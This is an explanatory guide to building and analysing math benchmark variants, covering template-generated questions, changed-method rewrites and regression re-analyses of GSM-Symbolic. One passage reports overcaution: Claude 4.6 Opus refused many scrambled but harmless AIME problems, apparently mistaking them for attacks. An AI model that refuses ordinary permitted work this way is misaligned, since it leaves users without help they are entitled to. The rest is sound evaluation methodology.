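*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two other kinds of variant for engineering problems. One supplies the specialist knowledge the problem requires, and the other removes the story and leaves only the mathematics. For the pens problem, the second would be "Calculate 7 × 6 ÷ 3". A model that gets this right but fails the word problem can do the arithmetic, so its difficulty lies in reading the problem or choosing the calculation.

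To produce more same-method variants, the team can write a template in which n pens cost c euros and the question asks for the price of m pens, which is m × c / n. Suppose n runs from 3 to 6, the price of one pen from 2 to 5 euros, and m from 7 to 12. If the program picks the price of one pen first and multiplies it by n to get c, every answer is a whole number. The team should leave out cases where m is a multiple of n, because they allow a shortcut (nine pens cost three times as much as three), and cases where the answer is still 14. That leaves 68 questions with 20 different answers, compared with five answers for the remora template.

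Using the same ranges for the half-price variant can produce an ambiguous question, such as "Four pens cost 12 euros and every pen after the third is half price; what do nine cost?" If 12 euros is the price without the discount, nine pens cost 18 euros. If the fourth pen was already half price, they cost about 20.57 euros. The template's formula would return one of these numbers without warning, but someone who solves the finished question from its wording alone might notice the ambiguity. Starting the discount after the nth pen, instead of always after the third, fixes the problem.

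The half-price question in the table also has a flaw, because a model that wrongly reasons "four more pens, so four more euros" still gets the right answer, 10. If three pens cost 12 euros instead, the right answer is 20, the old calculation gives 28, and adding one euro per extra pen gives 16. Builders should work out the answers that likely wrong methods would give and change the numbers until all the answers differ.

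### How GSM-Symbolic came about

Mirzadeh and colleagues followed a similar procedure. They turned each of their 100 GSM8K questions into a template by marking the names and numbers that could change, then specifying the values each could take and conditions such as divisibility. Automated checks confirmed that no original value remained in the template, and that the original values met the conditions and gave the original answer. The researchers read ten of the 50 questions generated from each template. After testing all their models, they looked again at any question that fewer than two models had solved.

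GSM-Symbolic also introduced harder versions with extra clauses, and a version called GSM-NoOp in which an added clause seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. GSM-NoOp lowered the accuracy of models tested in 2024 by up to 65%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers close to the original range, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the new numbers were systematically larger. They also dispute the statistical significance of many of the reported drops. To compare the numbers, they add up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly reflects how many digits the model has to handle. With all numbers written as digits, the original pen question (3, 6 and 7) scores 2.1 and the same-method variant (4, 12 and 9) scores 2.6. A few lines of code can compare these scores for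 originals and variants, which would reveal such a shift before release.

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the templates in 15 languages. The original release had no program for reading the templates, so they wrote one. Other researchers had reported mismatches in GSM-Symbolic, so the new test suite fills each template with its default values and checks that the result matches the original question. They added tests whenever they found a new kind of error.

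They also generated 20 questions from each template, gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, and read the model's reasoning for every template it got wrong. One question asked how much more likely someone is to roll a number above 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%, so the answer could be a ratio or a difference of 25 percentage points. They added "expressed as percentage points" to the question.

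### MATH-Perturb and its successors

Filling in a template nearly always gives a same-method variant. To get changed-method variants for *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds to edit the hardest problems in MATH. The students wrote a same-method and a changed-method version of each problem, keeping both as close as possible to the original wording while changing the answer. After quality checks, 279 pairs remained.

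In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and someone picks three at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the changed-method version, the three present in a specific order, and the question asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit between the other two, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong attempts, it reduced the new question to the old one and answered 1/12.

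The students rechecked their own work, and another annotator independently checked each answer. To measure how close each variant was to its original, Huang and colleagues divided the number of edits by the original's length, and also compared embeddings. When they used each changed-method problem to search all 279 originals, the top result was almost always the problem it came from. They didn't let the tested models run code, because a brute-force search solves many of the problems without any insight.

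The source problems came from both the training and test splits of MATH, which helps to reveal memorisation. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training split, but only 7.3% of their same-method variants. For problems from the test split, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the same-method variants.

In early 2025, most of the 18 models did about as well on the same-method variants as on the originals, but typically lost 10 to 25 points on the changed-method ones. For example, o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the same-method variants and 78.5% on the changed-method ones. The students were told to make the changed-method problems require harder skills, so some of the loss is due to the added difficulty.

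Those models are now out of date, and the newer results below come from other tests, so they don't show how much models have improved on MATH-Perturb itself. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that keep the solution method the same, putting five sets of new numbers into each of 248 grade-school problems. In English, GPT-4.1 fell from 96.4% to 81.5%, but GPT-5 fell only from 96.8% to 92.8% and Gemini 3.0 Pro from 98.0% to 94.4%. Xu and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could, but they couldn't for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, so reasoning may explain part of the difference.

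*RIDE* (2025) rewrites problems to make them harder, guided by item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. Two newer models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, still did worse on the rewritten problems than on the originals.

### Checking answers with a model

Reading every question where a strong model disagrees with the answer key is an efficient way to find errors, but it misses questions where both make the same mistake. The team should therefore also check a random sample of the questions where the model and the key agree.

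The check can also favour the model that performs it. Huang and colleagues reviewed every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key, and o1-mini was one of the models they tested. They were therefore sure to review any error in the key that lowered o1-mini's score, but could miss errors that lowered only other models' scores. Enevoldsen and colleagues avoided this by leaving Claude out of their comparison.

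Deleting questions that the checking model can't solve can also remove valid ones that are too hard for it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *ReverseMath*, which turns problems around so that a number from the original becomes the new answer. The pen question could become "Three pens cost 6 euros; how many can you buy for 14?", with 7 as the answer. Gemini-3-Flash rewrites each problem and then tries to solve it. The program keeps the problem only if Gemini gets the expected answer, which removes many ambiguous questions.

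A reversed problem can be easier than its original. On AIME 2025, all 11 of the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 models did better on the reversed problems, by 7 to 32 points. Zhao and colleagues think low starting scores and the small number of problems partly explain this. But when so many models improve together, the new problems are probably easier. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while a number taken from the text of a problem is often small and easier to guess.

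Reversible edits can be checked automatically. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order, and explained the rule to the model where necessary. A script could undo each change and confirm that the original text came back. They also had to prevent reversed text from producing control codes, such as a backspace that silently deletes a character.

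On these problems, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while one open 7-billion-parameter model lost 53%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. The score alone would have suggested that Claude couldn't do the mathematics, so builders should read a sample of the failures before interpreting the score.

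After these checks, the team should freeze the set. It can publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file does, to show later that it didn't adjust the questions to suit the results. If someone finds an error after scoring has begun, the team should correct it, give the set a new version number, and rescore every model, including the baseline.

### Rewriting Putnam problems

The Putnam Competition is a very difficult mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made five variants of each of 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Four of the variants only rename the quantities, using descriptive words, unrelated nouns, misleading terms (a volume might be called "surfacearea") or random letters. Renaming doesn't change the mathematics, so the original solution still applies.

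The fifth variant, called a kernel rewrite, keeps the plan of the solution but changes the setting and the answer. For example, for positive numbers, one can prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) by starting from the fact that a square is never negative, expanding the square and moving terms. The same steps prove that a + b + c ≥ 2√(ab + ac).

OpenAI's o3 model breaks the official solution into steps, replaces the mathematical objects, carries the changes through the proof and writes the new question. Five o3 judges must then all accept the result in two consecutive rounds. Of the 1,051 rewrites, 64 failed at least one round and needed repair.

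Most of the 18 models lost only a few points when the names changed, but the median loss on kernel rewrites was 10.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model tested on 76 problems, fell from 56.6% to 32.9%.

Some of this loss comes from harder questions. A separate model compared each rewrite with its source without seeing any scores, and rated 487 rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as equally difficult. The average loss on those 537 was only 3.4 points.

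The quality check is also weaker than Hao and colleagues' calculation suggests. They put the chance of a flawed rewrite getting through at less than one in ten billion, but this assumes that the judges' errors are independent. All five judges are the same model that wrote the question, so they will tend to miss the same flaws. A human audit of a tenth of the accepted rewrites, about 105 questions, found no substantive errors. This is better evidence, but it is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%.

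### Replacing the right option by "none of the others"

Multiple-choice questions take much less work to edit. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. If the options for the pen question are 10, 12, 14 and 21, this phrase replaces 14. A model that remembers 14 can't select it and has to rule out the other three.

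They tried this on 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private set, and individual losses ranged from 10% to 93%. The accuracy of o3-mini, the best model on the original questions, fell from 89% to 65% on MMLU in English.

Scores on the edited questions also depend on how readily a model chooses "none of the others". GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the edited MMLU questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding that option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that it is rarely correct.

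A builder can measure this tendency by making a second version in which the phrase replaces a wrong option. If a model picks the phrase 9% of the time when the phrase is the correct answer and 8% when it is not, the model's choice hardly depends on the question.

This edit doesn't work for some questions. "Which of these cities is the largest?" still has a correct answer after the largest city is removed, because the next largest becomes correct. Sánchez Salido and colleagues filtered out questions that already had options such as "all of the above", but a search for such phrases wouldn't find questions like this one. The method also works only on multiple-choice tests.

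### Sampling fresh questions from a generator

A template program can generate questions after a model has finished training, so the model can't have seen them unless the program happens to repeat an old one. Wu and colleagues relied on this for RandomCalculation. Enevoldsen and colleagues released their code so that anyone can draw a new set, and Hao and colleagues can generate new kernel rewrites the same way.

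Redrawing the numbers in each problem also shows how much a ranking depends on one particular set. Xu and colleagues recommend using at least five versions of each problem with different numbers. When they did this and averaged the scores, instead of using one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third place to seventh.

The main weakness is that a model that has learned the template still passes. Small templates can also generate questions that were in the training data. The pen template has only 68 questions, so if the model trained on 30 of them, a new sample of five would include about two of those 30. The program should therefore check every new question against the training set.

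### People or language models as authors

The Putnam pipeline processed 1,051 problems in under three hours, a pace that 12 PhD students editing by hand could hardly match. Most builders now combine automated and manual work. Enevoldsen and colleagues let their 24 translators use a language model, and all of them did. In MGSM-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the templates and native speakers corrected the translations.

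A model's writing style can favour related models, as it did in the Greek study. MGSM-Pro may have a similar problem, because it tests several Gemini models on text that a Gemini model translated. A builder can check for this by having people write some of the questions and seeing whether one model family's lead shrinks on them.

Human authors make mistakes, and they may disagree about what counts as a small edit. If they do, scores will differ between questions by different authors, and a builder can notice this only by recording who wrote each question. Enevoldsen and colleagues attach a note to each template giving the source language, the model that helped and the translator's proficiency.

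### Many variants of few questions, or few variants of many

Builders vary widely in how they divide their effort. *Beyond Compression* (2026) takes 100 competition problems and adds three paraphrases, three versions with new numbers and five translations of each. With the originals, that makes 1,200 questions, to which each model gives a total of 22,400 answers.

Dividing the total number of variants by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same question, but the real correlation will differ from test to test.

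| Test | Source questions | Variants of each | Total | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 196 |
| Beyond Compression, new numbers | 100 | 3 | 300 | 150 |
| MGSM-Pro, new numbers | 248 | 5 | 1,240 | 413 |
| MATH-Perturb, changed method | 279 | 1 | 279 | 279 |
| Putnam kernel rewrites | 1,051 | 1 | 1,051 | 1,051 |

By this measure, GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 questions are worth fewer than MATH-Perturb's 279.

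Many variants of one question help show how reliably a model solves that kind of problem. On a single pen question, a model that usually fails can get lucky and score the same as one that always succeeds. Ten pen questions would normally be enough to distinguish them.

If the team has too few source questions to estimate a general gain, leaving out one or two templates will noticeably change the result.

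### Public or private release

Publishing a test lets other people find its faults. Długosz and colleagues could discover the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic because its questions were public. But public questions can end up in training data.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues treat the larger loss on MMLU than on their private questions as a sign of such leakage. But the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, which could also explain the gap. They also claim that models lose more in each set's original language than in translation, as one would expect if models had memorised the originals, but their averages show slightly larger losses in translation. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and the loss on the private set was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

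When a test is private, outsiders can't check the answer key. According to Enevoldsen and colleagues, the MGSM-Pro team has not released its templates or the code that generates the questions. In English, GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Qwen 3.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS 120B all scored between 92.7% and 94.4% on the versions with new numbers. One possible reason such different models stop at almost the same score is that a few per cent of the questions are faulty. Anyone with the templates could check whether the models fail on the same questions.

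Private questions also don't stay entirely private once someone tests a commercial model through its provider's servers, because the provider receives every question.

A reasonable compromise is to generate two sets by the same procedure, then publish one with the code and keep the other hidden. The hidden set needs its own templates, because otherwise anyone could reproduce its questions with the published code. If later models score clearly higher on the public set than on the hidden one, while older models score about the same on both, the public set has probably leaked into the later models' training data.

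### When to refresh

A new version is due when this gap appears, when the best models get nearly everything right, or when the models being tested were trained on data from after the test's release. New numbers are enough if the models may have memorised answers, but the team needs new templates if the models may have learned the old ones.

If the team refreshes the test too rarely, leaked questions can inflate the scores, but refreshing it too often, or without a link to the old version, makes scores impossible to compare. Suppose the original model scores 62% on the old version and the trained models average 64% on a new one. If the original model would have scored 58% on the new version, the gain is six points, not two. The team therefore has to run the original model on each new version.

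## Telling a failure to generalise from a harder or badly made test

Suppose the team has built and frozen a variant with 200 questions from 40 new templates. The three trained models average 68% on the original test and 48% on the variant. This 20-point drop does not prove that they memorised the old templates, because the model the team started from, which never had the extra training, also drops from 62% to 47%.

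### Comparing gains instead of drops

| | Original test | Variant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62% | 47% | −15 |
| After training | 68% | 48% | −20 |
| Gain | +6 | +1 | −5 |

Fifteen of the 20 points were there before training, so training can't have caused them. The team should compare the two gains instead. Dividing the gain on the variant by the gain on the original test gives the share of the gain that transfers, which here is one sixth. Both gains must be measured from the same untrained baseline.

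The team can put an interval on this share by resampling:

1. Draw three training runs at random, allowing repeats, and keep each run's scores on the two tests together.
2. Draw 40 templates from each test in the same way, with all five questions from each. If every variant template is an edit of an original one, draw them in pairs.
3. Recalculate both gains, including the baseline's scores on the drawn templates, and divide one by the other.
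4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose the runs that scored 65%, 67% and 72% on the original test score 46%, 48% and 50% on the variant. Their gains are 3, 5 and 10 points on the original and −1, 1 and 3 points on the variant. The team should average the gains on each test before dividing the variant gain by the original gain. Dividing first gives shares of −33%, 20% and 30%, which average only 6% because the run with the smallest original gain lowers the average.

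Resampling the runs alone gives an interval from −33% to 30%, which is probably too narrow because three runs allow only ten different combinations. Resampling the templates causes a worse problem, because the share is meaningless when the original gain is zero or less. With the standard error of 3.7 points estimated earlier for the six-point gain, that would happen in about one resample in 20.

A team with so few runs should report both gains and the difference between them, which doesn't require dividing one gain by the other. The three runs gain 4, 4 and 7 points less on the variant than on the original, a mean difference of 5 points with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 9.3. So the gain doesn't fully transfer on these questions, although the share that does is very uncertain. Counting the uncertainty from templates would widen the interval for the difference too.

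Floors and ceilings also distort the share, because points are harder to gain near 0% or 100%. Training raised the odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) on the original test from 62/38 to 68/32, a factor of 1.3. The same factor would add only 1.4 points on a variant where the baseline scores 5%, and 1.1 points where it scores 95%. The share would be about a quarter or a fifth, even though training had multiplied the odds equally on both tests. At 47%, the factor would add 6.6 points, so a floor doesn't explain why the team gained only one.

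### A gain that transferred in part

In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a real case with repeated training runs. They trained AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) to improve machine-learning programs with tools that check data and code. Their control recipe rewarded only the final result, while their method, SPICE, also rewards individual tool calls. A frozen copy of the model calculates how probable each call is with and without a summary of a verified solution. A call earns a positive reward if the summary makes it more probable.

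Yu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80 tasks, with three seeds per recipe. Another 25 tasks reused the training templates with new data, and ten out-of-distribution tasks used data sources or prediction targets left out of training. Each trained model attempted every task ten times. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
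| Untrained model | 35.6 | 31.0 |
| Control, three seeds | 48.0, 46.8, 48.8 | 44.0, 42.0, 43.0 |
| SPICE, three seeds | 69.2, 68.0, 68.8 | 48.0, 47.0, 49.0 |

On average, SPICE beat the control by 20.8 points on the in-distribution tasks and 5.0 points on the out-of-distribution tasks, and every SPICE run beat every control run on both sets. About 24% of SPICE's advantage transferred, with a range of roughly 13% to 35% allowing only for variation between runs. Difficulty explains little of the shortfall, since the untrained model scored only 4.6 points lower on the out-of-distribution tasks.

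These figures compare SPICE with the control. Relative to the untrained model, SPICE gained 33.1 points on the original tasks and 17.0 on the new ones, so 51% of its gain carried over. The control gained 12.3 and 12.0 points, so 98% of its gain carried over. Most of what SPICE added beyond the control's gain therefore didn't carry over. SPICE's lower share is a reason not to expect a 20-point advantage over the control on other tasks, but not a reason to prefer the control, because SPICE still had the higher success rate on the new tasks.

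The weak point is the small number of out-of-distribution tasks. A five-point advantage is five more successes in 100 attempts, and each task gets ten attempts, so a single task could account for the whole advantage. More training seeds wouldn't fix this. All six runs also started from the same partly trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the earlier training stage were repeated. On 30 tasks from an outside benchmark, MLS-Bench-Lite, one SPICE model scored 24.6, one control model 18.1 and the untrained model 12.8, which is some further evidence of transfer.

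### Retesting only the questions a model solved

If a builder makes variants only of the questions a model got right, perhaps because changing the others seems pointless, the model's score will drop even if the variants are no harder. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 200 questions. It solves about 140 on the first attempt. If it attempts those 140 again, it solves about 98. Its score on them has fallen from 100% to 70%, although neither the model nor the questions have changed.

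Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the false drop smaller. If m is the average chance of solving a question and v is the variance of that chance between questions, the share of solved questions that the model solves again is

m + v/m.

When every question has the same chance of being solved, v is zero and the share is m. When the model always solves some questions and never solves the others, the formula gives 100% and there is no false drop. When the chances average 68% with a standard deviation of 30 points between questions, it gives 81%, a false drop of 19 points.

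Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this. The model may then answer an identical question the same way every time, but slightly rewording a borderline question can still change whether the model gets it right.

The remedy is to make variants of a random sample of questions, including ones the model failed. If variants exist only for the questions it solved, the model should answer the originals again with a new answering seed, and the variant score should be compared with that second score. If the model gets 81% on the second attempt and 79% on the variants, the real drop is about two points. Variants of questions that training seemed to fix need the same comparison, because the model got some of those right by luck too.

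### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

The best-known argument about such a drop concerns GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 new versions of each of 100 GSM8K questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated it as 50 separate tests of 100 questions. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the upper end of the 50 new scores, often more than one standard deviation above their mean. The researchers suggested that the original questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

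The models were already trained, so there was no score from before training to subtract. The drop could have occurred because the models had memorised the originals, because the variants were harder, or by chance, and the debate has been about how much each contributed.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, raised two objections. The first was that the differences in scores could be due to chance. When Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, they treated the original score as exact. But it comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. For the models with published ranges, the 50 new scores fell largely within the range expected by chance around the original score. Llama3-8B-instruct, for example, scored 74% on the originals and between about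 69% and 81% on the new sets.

Their second objection was that the new questions might involve harder arithmetic. In the original question behind Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a child's toys add up to 62 and the answer is 14. The template draws totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models got additions of different sizes right, and used this to predict the effect of smaller ranges. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chance of getting all three calculations right rose from 82.1% to 86.6%, a difference of 4.5 points, which is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. This is one template out of 100, though, and it may not be typical.

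Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix to their paper. They concede that their results aren't statistically significant if one accepts the assumptions behind the first objection, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a grade-school question doesn't solve it with a probability of 80%. If o is the original question and x is the same question with new names, a true reasoner should have

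P(x correct | o correct) = 1 and P(x correct | o wrong) = 0.

They show that Gemma2-9B doesn't behave like this. That is fair evidence that the model is unreliable, but not that it memorised the originals. A model that solves some questions 70% of the time, whatever the names, would also break the first condition because of the selection effect described above. Memorisation would make the originals easier on average than their renamed versions. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, scores on the originals were much closer to the middle of the scores on the new versions than when they changed the numbers.

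They also defend the size of the numbers in their questions. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9B-it's answers and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. For solutions with four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, while the reported drop was eight. So for this model, arithmetic errors probably explain some of the drop but not most of it.

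### The re-analysis with a mixed model

Długosz and colleagues later reran 20 of the 25 models and analysed the answers with a mixed model. This is a regression that combines effects shared by all questions with an adjustment for each template. In symbols,

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁V + uₜ,

where P is the chance that a language model answers a question from template t correctly. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The term uₜ shows how easy the template is for that model, and the regression assumes that these values follow a normal distribution around zero. β₁ is the quantity of interest. Raising e to the power β₁ gives an odds ratio, which is below 1 if the model does worse on the new versions.

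The adjustment means that the regression compares each original with its own 50 versions, and doesn't treat 5,000 related questions as independent. Clustered standard errors handle that too, but a mixed model also makes it easy to add other explanations. The second version of the regression is

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁V + β₂N + uₜ,

where N measures the size of the numbers in the question, roughly by counting their digits. β₁ now estimates the difference between originals and new versions whose numbers are equally large. To get intervals, Długosz and colleagues drew the templates with replacement 2,000 times and refitted the regression each time.

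Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop at the 5% level. After a correction for running 20 tests, only phi-2, an early small model, did. The table lists the eight, and its last column shows whether the effect was still significant, before that correction, once the regression included number size.

| Model | Originals | New versions | Odds ratio | With number size | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
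| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

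The odds ratios make the change look larger than the overall scores do. For phi-2, the regression gives an odds ratio of 0.23, while the two overall scores give 0.44. The regression estimates the change within a typical template. The overall scores also average in very easy and very hard templates, whose scores can hardly change, so the overall change looks smaller.

Controlling for number size removed the significance in four of the eight cases, but that doesn't mean number size explained all four drops. The change in the estimate is more informative here. For Phi-3.5-mini, number size accounts for about half of the effect on the regression's logarithmic scale. For gemma-2b, the odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough to make a borderline result non-significant.

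The other 12 results aren't evidence against a drop, either, because with only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 7.1-point drop, for instance, wasn't significant. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. This suggests that the originals were somewhat easier for these models, but it doesn't show why. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easy numbers, every model would have benefited.

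Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompts on the eight models. Two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. With the simpler of these, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. Its earlier 20-point drop disappeared, which suggests the drop came more from weak arithmetic than from memorised solutions.

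For five of the eight models, the drop wasn't significant with any of the new prompts. This may partly be another selection effect, because these models were chosen for having a significant drop with the first prompt. Some of them probably had bad luck with that prompt and would show a smaller drop in a second test anyway.

The rerun also disagrees with the original study on basic scores. In the table by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Gemma-7b falls from 50.0% to 25.6%, the largest drop between the two tests. In the rerun it hardly changes (48.0% and 47.7%). Długosz and colleagues suspect that different model versions or small differences in the prompts explain the disagreement. But in the original table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same GSM-Symbolic score and standard deviation, as do the models in each of four other pairs, so some rows may be copying errors.

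So the claim that these drops show an absence of reasoning was much too strong for the evidence. But the re-analysis doesn't rule out memorisation. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. They tested only open models from the original study, with at most 27 billion parameters, so we can't conclude much about current models from either side's results.

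### Harder questions

The team can estimate the gain to expect from the variant's difficulty alone, using the same idea as the second regression. It first sorts the questions on both tests into bands by how often the original model solves them over many attempts. It then measures how much training helped in each band of the original test. The numbers here are invented to fit the running example.

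| How often the original model solves them | Questions on original test | Gain on original test | Questions on variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 100 | 2 points | 60 |
| About 50% | 60 | 14 points | 65 |
| About 10% | 40 | 4 points | 75 |

If the gain depended only on difficulty, the gain on the variant should be 0.30 × 2 + 0.325 × 14 + 0.375 × 4, or about 6.7 points. The team saw one point, so the harder questions don't explain the shortfall. If almost all the variant's questions had come from the bottom band, the expected gain would have been close to four points, and a small gain would have been weaker evidence of a failure to generalise.

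The attempts used to sort the questions must be separate from those used to measure the gain, or luck in the sorting attempts will distort the comparison.

### Prompts and answer keys

The choice of prompt can hide a drop in score as well as create one. When Długosz and colleagues replaced the usual prompt for Llama-3-8B with two more structured ones in plain language, its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% and 16%, and it often gave no answer. Its drop on the new versions was no longer significant, but its score on the originals was already so low that it had little room to fall. To check for this, researchers can run the original and trained models on both tests with at least two prompts and see whether the baseline still performs normally. A real failure to transfer should appear with every prompt that works.

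Wrong answer keys lower both models' scores, so they affect the drop from the original test to the variant much more than the share of the gain that carries over. If wrong keys alone explained the original model's fall from 62% to 47%, about 24% of the variant's keys would have to be wrong. The trained models would then fall from 68% to about 51.5%, leaving a gain of 4.5 points. Random errors, even at that implausibly high rate, wouldn't reduce a six-point gain to one. Errors concentrated in the questions that training helps with could, so the team should check the keys for a sample of those questions first.

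Ambiguous questions are a worse problem, because a better model may be more likely to choose a reading that doesn't match the answer key. GSM-NoOp, the version of GSM-Symbolic with irrelevant clauses, has some questions like this. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the customer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the donation as irrelevant, so their answer is $60. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. That is probably a mistake, but the word "if" suggests that the donation should affect the answer.

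*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post about how 2026 models handle these questions, reports that the drop is much smaller after removing questions where the added clause might affect the answer. Having people answer the finished questions without the answer key, as recommended earlier, should catch most of these questions.

### Variants that are too easy

A badly made test can also make a model seem to generalise when it doesn't. Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026), in *PĀŅINI*, trained a network to predict a robot's movements from sequences of instructions such as grasp, lift and place, then tested it on sequences in an order it had never seen. It apparently did better on the new sequences, with an error of 0.012, compared with 0.044 on familiar ones.

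The reason was that the familiar sequences included a rotation around a randomly chosen axis, which is hard to predict, and the new ones didn't. Debnath and Roy Choudhury found this themselves and don't claim better generalisation. In a second experiment, on robot bodies with more legs and longer limbs than those in training, the error rose from 0.0002 to 0.043.

To catch this, a builder can list the operations each test requires and compare scores only on those the tests share. Here that would mean leaving the rotation out of the familiar sequences. Another quick check is to run an untrained or very simple model on both tests. If that model also does better on the variant, the variant is easier.

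### What a control benchmark needs

When a gain fails to appear on a control benchmark, a separate test of the same ability from another source, the benchmark itself may be at fault. TrueDetective, the control for the MuSR murder mysteries, had this problem because the model scored barely above chance on it before training. A control should meet several conditions before anyone trains a model:

- The original model scores well above guessing and well below 100%, so that there is room to move in both directions.
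- Solving its questions takes the ability named in the claim and little else. A textbook test full of geometry would be a poor control for a claim about percentages.
- The original model already gives its answers in a readable form. Otherwise training can raise the score by fixing the format alone.
- It has enough independent questions to detect the gain that full transfer would produce. For six points, that is roughly 240 under the assumptions used earlier.
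- A model known to be better at the task scores clearly higher on it.

People often skip the last condition, although it is easy to check. The team could run a larger model from the same family on the textbook problems. If the larger model is much better at word problems elsewhere but no better on these, the test can't detect the ability, and a flat score for the trained models isn't evidence that they failed to generalise. If the larger model scores 15 points higher and the trained models don't improve, the failure to transfer is probably real.
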